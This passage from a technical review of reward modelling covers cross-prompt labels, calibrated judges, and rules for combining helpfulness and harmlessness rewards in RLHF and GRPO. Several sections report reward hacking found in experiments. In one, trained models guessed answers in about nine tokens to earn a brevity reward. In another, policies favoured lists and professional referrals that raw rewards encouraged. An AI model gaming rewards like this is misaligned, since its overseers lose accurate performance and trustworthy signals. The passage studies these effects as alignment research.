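and the offsets cancel only if they are equal. In the earlier example with prompts A and B, A1 scored 2.0, and B1 scored 0.5 originally and 3.5 with the offset. A1 should beat B1 82% of the time on the original scores but only 18% of the time on the shifted ones, so a modest number of such comparisons would show which scores were right.

One link connects two prompts, so n − 1 well-placed links can in principle connect n prompts, leaving only the unit and one constant for the whole dataset undetermined. Each link needs enough labels for a reliable estimate, and errors build up along a chain of links, so a denser network is better.

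Sun and colleagues recommend cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason. They expect the labels to be more accurate, assuming that labellers make fewer mistakes when the gap in quality between two answers is larger. A language model's answers to the same question are often about equally good, but its answers to different questions vary more in quality because it handles some questions better than others. Sun and colleagues prove that mixing prompts raises the expected share of correct labels when each prompt's scores have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution around their mean and labellers' accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate.

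In one example from their formulas, scores are normally distributed and labellers get 67.5% of same-prompt pairs right. If prompt means vary as much as responses to a single prompt do, the variance of the score gap doubles for cross-prompt pairs, and labellers get 72.5% of them right. This assumes that a gap of a given size is just as easy to see across prompts. Labellers may do worse when comparing, for example, a tax answer with a poem.

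Sun and colleagues tested the idea with six language models and two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They used an existing reward model as the labeller and added noise to its choices. They then trained small reward models on 40,000 of these labels and used each to pick the best of 500 responses to new prompts. The reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs.

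They then varied how much the two responses to a prompt differed by taking either the middle two or the best and worst of ten ranked responses. Same-prompt training on the middle pairs often produced reward models that gave no improvement, and cross-prompt training helped a great deal. The advantage of cross-prompt training shrank when the pairs were the best and worst responses. Randomly drawn pairs had average gaps close to those of the middle pairs, so cross-prompt training may often help with ordinary preference data.

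These experiments don't test whether the links produced a correct common level, because best-of-500 selection ignores offsets. The simulated labeller also had offsets of its own. If developers had trained it on same-prompt comparisons, its cross-prompt choices depended partly on arbitrary constants, which the new reward models would have copied. The results do suggest that learning from cross-prompt pairs carries over to choices within a prompt.

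Sun and colleagues also tried a classifier that ignores the pairing. It treats each winner as a positive example and each loser as a negative one, and uses the log odds of winning as the score:

loss = −log σ( r(x₁,y⁺) ) − log σ( −r(x₂,y⁻) )

This loss penalises an offset even when both responses answer the same prompt. For scores of 0.5 and −0.5 it is 0.95, and adding 3 to both scores raises it to 2.61. But with same-prompt pairs, every prompt has as many winners as losers, so the zero falls near the midpoint of each pair, as it does with the penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues. When pairs cross prompts, a prompt with good answers has more winners, which raises its scores. The classifier generally did better than the Bradley–Terry model, except when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

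### Whether the question has an answer

A more basic objection to cross-prompt comparison is that "which answer is better for its own question?" may have no definite meaning. Suppose one response correctly names the capital of France and another proves a hard theorem with one gap in the argument. The first does everything its prompt asked, while the second may be far more valuable and much harder to write. A labeller judging completeness will choose the first, but one judging value may choose the second. Sun and colleagues settle the matter by assuming that every response has a fixed utility given its prompt, and their simulated labeller always had a score to consult.

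Ratings have the same problem. A rater who gives both responses a 3 has also weighed completeness against difficulty, usually by following the definitions of the rating levels. Labellers comparing responses across prompts need equally explicit instructions, for example to judge how fully each response completes the task in its own prompt. Different instructions would produce different offsets, so the instructions should match the intended use of the scores.

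Developers can use cross-prompt comparisons to partly check whether labellers share one scale. These comparisons create closed loops, such as A1 against A2, A2 against B1, and B1 against A1, so developers can apply the earlier test of whether any set of scores fits the choices. Responses to similar prompts may be easier to compare than responses to unrelated ones. Sun and colleagues mention an earlier method, RPO, that compares responses to similar questions and gives more weight to similar pairs.

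Labellers would also have to read two prompts for each comparison and might need to know about two subjects. The experiments used no human labellers, so they did not measure the cost or accuracy of such judgements.

### Two thresholds for a score and a noise level

When annotators split 60 to 40 on a pair, the two responses may be nearly equal, or one of them may divide opinion. The Bradley–Terry model represents both cases as a small gap. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use a model that gives each response a noise level s as well as a score r. A response's utility to a random person follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, and the first response wins with probability

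Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ, like σ, turns a number into a probability, but follows the normal distribution.

Comparisons alone can't separate the score from the noise. If two responses have scores of 1 and 0 and noise levels of 1, the first wins 76% of the time. Doubling both scores and both noise levels leaves this probability unchanged, and so does adding a constant to both scores. Fang and colleagues prove this for a single multiplier and a single constant. If every comparison stays within a prompt, each prompt can have its own multiplier as well as its own offset. With only one pair per prompt, the two scores and two noise levels are even less constrained, because there is only one probability to determine all four.

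Their remedy adds two yes-or-no labels for single responses, which record whether the response's utility is above a low threshold τ₁ and above a high threshold τ₂. This amounts to grading responses as bad, normal or good. The thresholds are the same for every prompt. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of passing them, and z₁ and z₂ are the numbers that Φ turns into q₁ and q₂, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

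r = τ₁ + s · z₁

The table applies these formulas to three responses, with thresholds at −1 and 1.

| Passes the low threshold | Passes the high threshold | Score r | Noise level s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 16% | 0 | 1 |
| 69% | 31% | 0 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 84% | 2 | 1 |

A single threshold would identify only the ratio (r − τ)/s. With a threshold at 0, for example, a response with a score of 1 and a noise level of 2 passes 69% of the time, and so does one with a score of 0.5 and a noise level of 1. Safe RLHF needs only one threshold because it assumes the same noise level for every response.

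In principle the threshold labels alone determine both numbers, but comparisons make the estimated differences more precise. Fang and colleagues train on the labels and comparisons together. They add a weighted loss to the comparison loss, for predicting whether each response falls below both thresholds, between them or above both. The comparison loss uses the share of annotators who preferred each response instead of a majority verdict. Keeping both losses throughout training prevents the kind of drift that Wang and colleagues saw in their second stage.

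Existing preference datasets usually lack such grades, so Fang and colleagues generated them. They scored each response with an external reward model or a language-model judge, subtracted the average, and placed the thresholds at a low and a high percentile of the scores. This avoids the expense of human grading, but the new model takes its zero and unit from the external scores. If the external model has an arbitrary offset on tax questions, its grades for tax answers will be too high or too low, and the new model will learn the same error. The noise level can also change meaning. A given external score always falls on the same side of a threshold, so when similar responses get different grades, the variation reflects how predictable the score is rather than how much people disagree.

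In a simulation, the method recovered both the scores and the noise levels, while models trained only on preferences did not. Fang and colleagues also report that it consistently outperformed other reward models on four datasets in which annotators often disagreed, and in PPO training and best-of-n selection. PPO training and best-of-n selection both depend on choices among responses to the same prompt, so the improvements don't show that the scores share a common level across prompts. Human grades for even a sample of responses would be a stronger anchor than generated grades.

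### Signals from satisfied and unsatisfied users

Users' reactions in real conversations are another source of absolute labels. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, and inferred what users thought of each response from their next message. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82% expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive.

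A language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted the reactions into five levels. Peng and colleagues gave positive labels to some unclear messages that were near clearly positive ones, then discarded the other unclear messages. This left 186,000 responses with one of four labels: explicit rejection (1), correction of an error (2), positive engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4).

They trained WildReward by ordinal regression. For each response, the model estimates the probability that the label y is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the loss penalises errors in each estimate. The score is

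r = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. The score is the expected label, so it lies between 1 and 4. An offset would change the probabilities and increase the loss, so the data determine the level. The loss doesn't require the four labels to be equally spaced, but the score does, because each step up adds one point.

The accuracy of the level depends on how well users' reactions are interpreted. People often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, so uncorrected feedback would teach the model that good refusals are bad. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. The correction raised the share of test pairs in which the four-billion-parameter model preferred an appropriate refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But it lowered the model's accuracy on harmless requests, where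 the helpful response should win, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

Users also differ in leniency, and each reaction comes from a single person. Peng and colleagues compared two training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other. The set with more users produced better reward models, as we would expect if individual habits average out. However, the test measured only choices between responses to the same prompt.

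The WildReward paper tested whether its model's scores were comparable across queries, using 948 responses from held-out conversations, each labelled positive or negative. Two of the researchers removed complaints that seemed to reflect personal taste rather than a poor response. The measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive response scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, whatever their prompts. An offset that varied randomly between prompts would push it towards 50%. WildReward did significantly better than several reward models trained on preference pairs.

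The comparison favours WildReward in one respect, because much the same procedure produced its training labels and the test labels, while the other models had learned a different notion of quality. A model could also do well by recognising the kinds of prompt that lead to complaints, without judging the responses. A stronger test would be to train the same network on the same conversations, once with ordinal labels and once with pairs. The Poolwise tests did use separate human ratings, but centering hurt both WildReward and the pairwise models, so those tests don't isolate the benefit of WildReward's training.

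Peng and colleagues also report a calibration error of 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for another reward model, ArmoRM. This error measures how well the gap between two responses' scores predicts which response is better, so it doesn't test the level of the scores.

### Scores as probabilities of being correct

A probability has a natural zero and a natural unit. If a judge gives many answers a score of 0.8, about 80% of them should be correct, whether the questions are easy or hard. Rescaling a Bradley–Terry score to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't make it a calibrated probability. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested this with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, and in one case the rescaled scores predicted a 90% success rate when the true rate was 47%.

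Agnihotri and Kapoor used a judge built by their company, FuturixAI, from a language model with about 27 billion parameters. They show it a problem and a response and ask whether the final answer is correct. An added output layer returns a probability for each option without generating any text. The judge answers twice, with the options in opposite orders, and they average the results to remove any preference for the option listed first. They then adjust the average, p:

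r = σ( a · log(p/(1 − p)) + b )

The constant b moves the level and a changes the unit. Both were fitted to 1,024 labelled answers that other language models had written to mathematics problems, and were then kept fixed. The fit gave a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, so a raw probability of 0.80 becomes 0.71. In tests on fixed benchmarks, about a hundred labels were enough.

Calibration alone doesn't make a judge useful. If half of all answers are correct, a judge that gives every answer 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore calibrated each judge on the same 100 labels and compared how well they separated correct answers from incorrect ones. On single answers to many different problems, their judge was right 73.5% of the time and Skywork-Reward-V2 66.8%. On RM-Bench's pairs of responses to the same prompt, Skywork-Reward-V2 led by 95.1%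 to 89.1%. This pattern fits the fact that pairwise training identifies score differences within a prompt but not across prompts. However, the two models also differ in size, and Skywork-Reward-V2 learned general preferences while the other model judged correctness.

The judge then served as the reward in training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems. The main comparison was with the judge's underlying language model used as an ordinary judge, whose probability came from its prediction of the next word.

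| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random reward | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Known correct answers | 76.9% |

Training with the calibrated judge worked almost exactly as well as training with the known answers, although the judge had no access to them. Its lead over the ordinary judge could be due to chance, and each result comes from a single training run. An offset would have made no difference to the training method, GRPO, but the scale of the rewards still mattered because Agnihotri and Kapoor left out the usual division by the standard deviation.

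Calibration could have failed as the policy changed, so it was checked on all 25,600 responses generated during training. Across ten score ranges, the gap between the mean score and the share of correct answers averaged 0.074 for the calibrated judge and 0.141 for the ordinary one. The calibrated judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy wasn't learning to exploit the judge. Scoring took 146 seconds of each 340-second training step, on a separate processor.

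The two constants, like a single tuned cutoff, can't correct errors that differ between kinds of problem. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the small model usually failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% were correct. Accuracy on MATH500 after that training was 74.1%, compared with 75.3% after training on the known answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

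Programming problems caused a similar failure. Only 74% of the answers that the judge gave a raw probability above 0.9 were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a judge can't see every bug without running the code. With the constants fitted to mathematics, the calibration error on code was 0.142, and refitting them to 100 labelled programming answers reduced it to 0.090.

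## Combining helpfulness and harmlessness scores

Ratings and calibrated probabilities can make one reward model's scores comparable across prompts. Developers who train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness must also combine the two scores into a single number for the policy to learn from, but the scores have different units and zeros. Comparisons within each property can't determine how to combine them, because labellers who pick the more helpful of two answers don't indicate how much harm a gain in helpfulness would justify.

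### Weighted sums

The usual rule is a weighted sum:

R(x,y) = w_h · r_h(x,y) + w_s · r_s(x,y)

where r_h is the helpfulness score and r_s the harmlessness score. Under KL-regularised training, the optimal policy's log odds between two responses to a prompt are then

log odds under π_ref + ( w_h · Δ_h + w_s · Δ_s ) / β

where Δ_h and Δ_s are the differences between the two responses' scores. Offsets of C_h(x) and C_s(x) add w_h · C_h(x) + w_s · C_s(x) to the reward of every response to the prompt, so they cancel from these differences whatever the weights.

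The scales of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores don't cancel, so doubling every harmlessness score has the same effect as doubling the harmlessness weight, w_s. Only the product of a reward model's weight and its unit affects the policy, so "equal weights" has no meaning until the units are fixed.

Suppose a prompt has a detailed answer and a cautious one, equally likely under the reference policy. Labellers find the detailed answer more helpful 82% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 1.5 points. A careful team finds the cautious answer more harmless 90% of the time, a gap of 2.2 points. With both weights at 1 and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the cautious answer 67% probability. If a hurried team with twice the noise labels harmlessness instead, the harmlessness gap shrinks to 1.1 points and the cautious answer gets 40%. The policy now favours the detailed answer, although the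 weights and people's underlying views are the same. Labellers may also be more consistent about some subjects than others, in which case the same weights trade helpfulness against harmlessness at different rates on different prompts.

Dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation gives both models a common unit, but that unit depends on the sample, and the division can enlarge trivial differences. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), which trains agents to operate mobile apps, avoids scaling each reward separately within a group of responses because doing so changes the rewards' effective weights.

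Developers can also try many weights and compare the resulting policies. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) does this with Bradley–Terry reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers don't need to know the rewards' units to choose a policy this way, but the chosen weight is only useful with the same two reward models.

### Rules that compare levels

In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm. Developers who want to prevent this can take the minimum of the two scores, multiply them, or switch between them as Llama 2 did. The results of all three rules depend on the scores' offsets.

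Suppose a plain answer scores 1 for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and a risky answer scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. The table shows which answer ranks higher under each rule, before and after adding 3 to both harmlessness scores. The switch rule uses the harmlessness score if it is below 0.5 and the helpfulness score otherwise.

| Rule | Original scores | Harmlessness offset of 3 |
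|---|---|---|
| Sum | Risky, 3 to 2 | Risky, 6 to 5 |
| Minimum | Plain, 1 to 0 | Risky, 3 to 1 |
| Product | Plain, 1 to 0 | Risky, 9 to 4 |
| Switch | Plain, 1 to 0 | Risky, 3 to 1 |

Unlike the members of an ensemble, helpfulness and harmlessness scores estimate different quantities, so taking their minimum assumes that a helpfulness score of 1 is as good as a harmlessness score of 1. No number of comparisons on helpfulness alone and harmlessness alone could justify that assumption.

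*Projection Optimization* (2025) describes a family of rules for combining rewards, set by a parameter p, that range from a weighted sum at p = 1 to the worst single score at p = −∞. It notes that when rewards are positive, these rules give Pareto optimal results, meaning that no objective can improve without another getting worse. Whether a Bradley–Terry score is positive depends on its offset, so a developer has to fix the offset before relying on this result.

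Systems that use such rules usually normalise first. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which ranks lists of recommendations, rescales each objective to between 0 and 1 across the lists sampled for the same request, then combines the objectives in a weighted geometric mean. It raises the lowest scores to a small positive floor before combining them, so that a single zero doesn't make the mean zero. *DARC* (2026) subtracts each scorer's mean for the prompt and divides by its standard deviation. Both methods remove the offsets, but the position of the zero then depends on which responses were sampled.

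Welfare economists have studied the same problem with people in place of reward models. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) consider a planner who ranks social outcomes using everyone's utility functions. If all utilities share one unit but each person's can shift by a separate constant, the planner can compare gains between people but not levels. Together with conditions such as treating everyone alike and respecting unanimous preferences, this leads to utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total utility. If the planner can compare levels but not gains, similar conditions lead to leximin, which favours the worst-off person and breaks ties by the next worst-off. If the planner can compare neither, Arrow's theorem leaves only dictatorship, where one person's preferences decide everything. Two reward models trained on separate comparisons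 are in this last position until a developer chooses weights, which give them a common unit, or anchors, which make their levels comparable.

The parallel is closest when the reward models represent groups of people. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) learns a reward model for each group from that group's comparisons and trains the policy to raise the lowest group's expected reward. If one group's scores are offset by −5 on average, that group may count as the worst-off under every policy, and training would then serve only that group.

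Adding up different people's rewards also requires more information than comparisons provide. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reviews work on distortion, the factor by which a policy learned from comparisons can fall short of the highest possible total welfare. When each annotator makes one comparison, every learning rule has a worst-case distortion of at least about η/2, where η is larger when annotators more consistently choose the option they value more. The bound grows with η because more consistent choices contain less information about how strongly people feel.

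### The probability of being good on every property

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, found a way to add scores without letting one property make up for another. (They are a different team from the one that compared ratings and preferences on HelpSteer2.) They call a response good if a labeller would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. If r_ref(x) is the reference response's score, the Bradley–Terry probability of being good is σ(r(x,y) − r_ref(x)). The policy trains on the logarithm of this probability:

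u(x,y) = log σ( r(x,y) − r_ref(x) )

Each property has its own reward model and reference reward, and the policy trains on the sum of the transformed rewards. Wang and colleagues call the transformation log-sigmoid-centered (LSC).

The offset cancels inside the brackets because both scores include it. A response that scores 3 points below the reference gets a reward of −3.05, one with the same score as the reference gets −0.69, and one that scores 3 points above it gets −0.05. Each extra point of score therefore adds almost a full point of reward well below the reference, but very little well above it.

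Their first theorem concerns a single property. Suppose we want a policy that behaves like the reference policy would if we kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, this policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · P(good | x,y)

KL-regularised training on u gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(u(x,y)/β). If u is log P(good | x,y), which equals log σ(r − r_ref) under the Bradley–Terry model, then at β = 1 the trained policy is the same as the reference policy conditioned on the response being good. Other values of β raise P(good | x,y) to the power 1/β, so a smaller β favours good responses more strongly.

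The second theorem covers several properties and assumes that judgements about them are independent for a given prompt and response. The probability that a response is good on all of them is then the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of their logarithms. Training on the sum of the transformed rewards therefore leads to the policy we would get by keeping only responses that are good on every property. Under this assumption, helpful responses can still be more harmful on average than unhelpful ones. It requires only that, for a particular response, a judgement about its helpfulness doesn't predict a judgement about its harmlessness.

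### Two examples

Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and a second response beats the reference 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores are log 99 and log 999 above the reference's, a difference of 2.3. At β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by about 10. With transformed rewards, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

Both responses are almost always better than the reference, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell the two apart. An error in this part of the scale does far more damage at the values of β that developers use. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 10²⁰ with raw scores and 1.2 with transformed scores.

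Their second example has two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being good on the first property | 90% | 45% |
| Probability of being good on the second property | 90% | 99% |
| Sum of raw scores above the references | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Probability of being good on both | 81% | 44.6% |

The raw sums are equal because the second response's very high score on one property makes up for its low score on the other. With β = 1, training on the raw sums leaves the odds between the responses unchanged, while training on the transformed sums multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by 0.81/0.446, or about 1.8.

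### Experiments with a small PaLM 2 model

Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's public comparisons, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained a reward model with 220 million parameters on half of each set and kept the other half for training the policy. The policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 language model, which they had first fine-tuned on the preferred helpfulness responses.

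The reference responses for harmlessness were variations on "I can't answer that". Almost any attempt at an answer is more helpful than a refusal, so helpfulness needed a higher reference point. Wang and colleagues drew 64 responses to each prompt from the starting policy and used the estimated 85th percentile of the responses' helpfulness scores as that reference point.

Wang and colleagues first trained for one property at a time with PPO, at several values of β. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model and with another version of PaLM 2, which compared the new responses with the starting policy's. In both evaluations, the transformed reward did better than the raw reward on both properties at every KL divergence from the starting policy. Matching the KL divergence mattered because the transformation also shrinks the rewards. For helpfulness, they used β from 0.02 to 0.14 with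 transformed rewards and from 0.09 to 0.29 with raw ones.

At similar KL divergences, training on transformed rewards produced fewer responses with very low scores and fewer with the very high scores that can be a sign of reward hacking. The policies also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional, both of which the raw rewards encouraged.

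Wang and colleagues compared the sum of the transformed helpfulness and harmlessness scores with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. They counted a response as a win if the larger reward model scored it above the starting policy's median on both properties. The transformed sum produced wins more often, both in PPO training and in best-of-n selection with up to 191 responses.

Transforming a single reward can't change which response to a prompt scores highest, so an improvement in best-of-n must come from how the transformed scores combine. In PPO training, the transformed rewards already did better than raw sums close to the starting policy, where there was little reward hacking. Their advantage became much larger further away, where the policies trained on raw sums got worse.

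However, the measure of success favoured the transformed sum, because the measure and the transformed sum both reward responses that are good on two properties at once. A raw sum can also produce responses that are excellent on one property and slightly below the median on the other, and these counted as failures. The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, which raises the same doubt as in the ensemble experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

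### Centering alone and log-sigmoid alone

Wang and colleagues also tested each half of the transformation separately on the helpfulness task. Centering alone gave the same performance as the raw reward, while the log-sigmoid alone made it worse.

How offsets affect training explains both results. Centering changes only the offset, so it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. PPO's value function also already removes much of the noise that an offset causes.

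Using the log-sigmoid alone amounts to setting the reference score to zero for every prompt, so the offset no longer cancels. Suppose two responses score 0.5 and −0.5 before an offset is added.

| Offset | Gap in raw reward | Gap after the log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.007 |

The arbitrary offsets determine how much the policy learns from each prompt. It learns almost nothing from the prompt with an offset of 5, because the offset makes both responses look excellent. On the prompt with an offset of −5, the transformation has almost no effect, so it doesn't protect against reward hacking.

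### The reference as a weight

The transformed sum has no explicit weights, but the references act as weights. Raising a response's score on one property by a small amount raises u by 1 − P(good) times that amount. If a response has a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness and a 50% chance on harmlessness, u rises by about 0.1 per point of helpfulness and 0.5 per point of harmlessness. If the developer raises the helpfulness reference by two points, the chance of being good on helpfulness falls to 55% and u rises by 0.45 per point of helpfulness, so the two properties count almost equally.

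Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and used the raw sums to guide their choice of references. For best-of-n, equal weights had worked best, so they used the starting policy's median score as the reference for both properties. For PPO, a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness had worked best, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. A developer still has to decide how much each property matters, but a reference response is easier to inspect than a weight because people can read it and judge whether it is good enough.

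A reference based on the starting policy's own responses can also set a poor standard. If most of that policy's answers to a dangerous question are harmful, a harmful answer can score above the median and count as good. A refusal is a safer reference for harmlessness because it sets much the same standard whatever the starting policy does. Estimating the reference also brings back a smaller version of the original problem, because any error in r_ref(x) is an offset that doesn't cancel.

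### Dependent judgements and noisy labels

The independence assumption can fail if, for example, people who find a detailed answer about medication helpful are also the ones who consider it harmless. Separate datasets for each property can't reveal this, because nobody judges the same response on both.

The size of the error depends on the response. If a response has a 90% chance of being good on each property, its chance of being good on both is between 80% and 90%, however the judgements are related. For probabilities of 45% and 99%, the range is 44% to 45%. The first response in the second example is therefore more likely to be good on both, even without independence. But if a response has a 50% chance on each property, its chance of being good on both could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, and the formula gives 25%. The error also grows with the number of properties. If two reward models measure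 nearly the same thing, such as accuracy and truthfulness, the formula counts it twice.

Label noise still affects the result. Suppose one answer has a 90% probability of being helpful and a 40% probability of being harmless, while another has 50% and 80%. The second is more likely to be both, by 40% to 36%. If the harmlessness labellers have twice the noise, the harmlessness probabilities move towards one half, to 45% and 67%, and the first answer becomes more likely to be both, by 40% to 33%. This change is reasonable if the noise comes from real disagreement, because fewer people would now call the second answer harmless, but if it comes from careless labelling, the policy becomes less cautious for no good reason.

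### A fixed threshold and a bounded reward

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, use a similar curve but one threshold τ for all prompts. They borrow its shape from economists' models of diminishing returns. In the version they selected, a harmlessness score r becomes

log(r − τ + 1), if r is above τ

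2(r − τ), otherwise

with τ = 0. They add the result to the untransformed helpfulness score. They trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on Anthropic's data, and a larger Gemma model compared its responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Leaving out ties, the transformed reward won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.

This success contrasts with Wang and colleagues' results, where a constant threshold of zero harmed performance. One likely reason is that this curve flattens more slowly. For the pair of responses in the table above, it gives gaps of 2.0, 1.4 and 0.17 with offsets of −5, 0 and 5, so the largest gap is 12 times the smallest, compared with more than 140 times for the log-sigmoid alone. The offset still changes how much harmlessness counts on each prompt, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues didn't compare their threshold with one that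 varies by prompt.

Their results were also sensitive to the slope below the threshold. Changing it from 2 to 1 made the model dodge questions and win only 7% of the helpfulness comparisons that weren't ties.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the LSC transformation, applied to a single reward, with several alternatives. The paper's own method, PAR, trains on the probability σ(r − r_ref) instead of its logarithm. The table shows results after one pass through the training data with PPO. Win rates are against the starting model and adjusted for length. MT-Bench tests conversation and is scored out of 10.

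| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| LSC | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

LSC prevented the collapse that training on raw scores caused, but it did worse than PAR and didn't stop the win rate from falling during training. Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should be bounded, but LSC has an upper limit of zero and no lower limit, so very bad responses can still get extreme rewards.

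The scale may also explain part of the difference. Rescaling scores to between 0 and 1 hardly changes the shape of the reward, but it shrinks the rewards, which has the same effect as raising β. PAR's rewards also lie between 0 and 1, and Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate when they used raw scores. A comparison at matched KL divergences, like the one Wang and colleagues made, would separate the effects of shape and scale.

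Fu and colleagues found that the centered S-shaped curves they tried consistently did better than the uncentered ones, as the theory of offsets predicts, but their experiments covered only one property at a time. Adding PAR rewards for two properties gives the expected number of properties on which a response is good. A response that is certainly good on one and certainly bad on the other therefore gets the same total as one with a 50% chance of being good on each, whereas the LSC sum is much higher for the second response.

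### Combining updates instead of scores

Another approach combines the changes that each reward would make to the policy. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates separate gradients for helpfulness and safety. It makes their contributions more equal when the gradients broadly agree, and removes the part of each that opposes the other when they conflict. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored an average of 5.59 for usefulness and 6.90 for harmlessness, compared with 5.11 and 6.41 for a method that combines the rewards first.

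ORPG centers the scores within each group of responses, so offsets cancel, but each reward's scale still matters. When the adjustment uses the square root of each gradient's length, quadrupling one reward's scale doubles its relative influence on the adjusted direction. Fang and colleagues therefore also put the two rewards on a shared scale.

### When one property is easier to satisfy

Training can fail to make a model good on every property, even when that goal is well defined. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. Each reward was either 0 or 1, so neither had an arbitrary offset or scale. The table shows results for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, where "solved" means at least one of four attempts was correct.

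| Reward | Problems solved | Average length in tokens | Responses both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Average of the two rewards | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Minimum of the two rewards | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Gated reward | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

When trained on the average, the model learned to guess in about nine tokens, because being brief is easier than being correct. The LSC sum would have the same problem here. Each transformed reward takes only two values, so if both use the same reference, the sum is just a rescaled average.

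The minimum rewards only responses that are both correct and short, but it produced fewer of them than the gated reward did. It also led to guessing. A long correct solution gets no reward under the minimum, while a short guess is sometimes right.

The gate gives credit for brevity only if the answer is correct:

R = R_correct · (1 + R_short) / 2

A wrong answer earns 0, a correct long one 0.5 and a correct short one 1. Adding the rewards and adjusting their weights was less reliable. In a related test with a reward for negative answers, giving correctness nine times the weight of that reward worked for this model but failed for a smaller one, which gave negative answers almost every time.

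Like the product of scores that OpenAI used for GPT-5, the gate needs a meaningful zero. For the gate, zero has to mean failure, which it does when the score comes from checking the final answer but not when it is a Bradley–Terry score.

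## Normalising rewards within each prompt: GRPO and GDPO

Many rules for combining rewards depend on the units or zeros of the scores. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train its R1 model, removes both before the policy learns from the scores. For each prompt it draws a group of responses, usually 8 or 16, and turns each score r into an advantage:

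A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

| Scores in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.82 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 101, 102, 103 | 102 | 0.82 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.008 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

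The second row adds an offset of 100 to the first, and the third row has gaps a hundred times smaller. All three groups produce the same update.

### Subtracting the mean

Subtracting the group mean from each score cancels the offset exactly, because both contain it, so there is no need for the value function that PPO uses to estimate it. The subtraction also removes the prompt's real average quality. Removing that made pooled selection worse in the Poolwise tests, but it does no harm here, because the policy only has to choose among responses to the same prompt.

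Some methods leave the response being scored out of the mean they subtract. In the first row, the response scoring 3 then gets 1.5 rather than 1 before the division. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for a group of G responses, leaving the response out always multiplies the result by G/(G − 1), so the choice only changes the step size.

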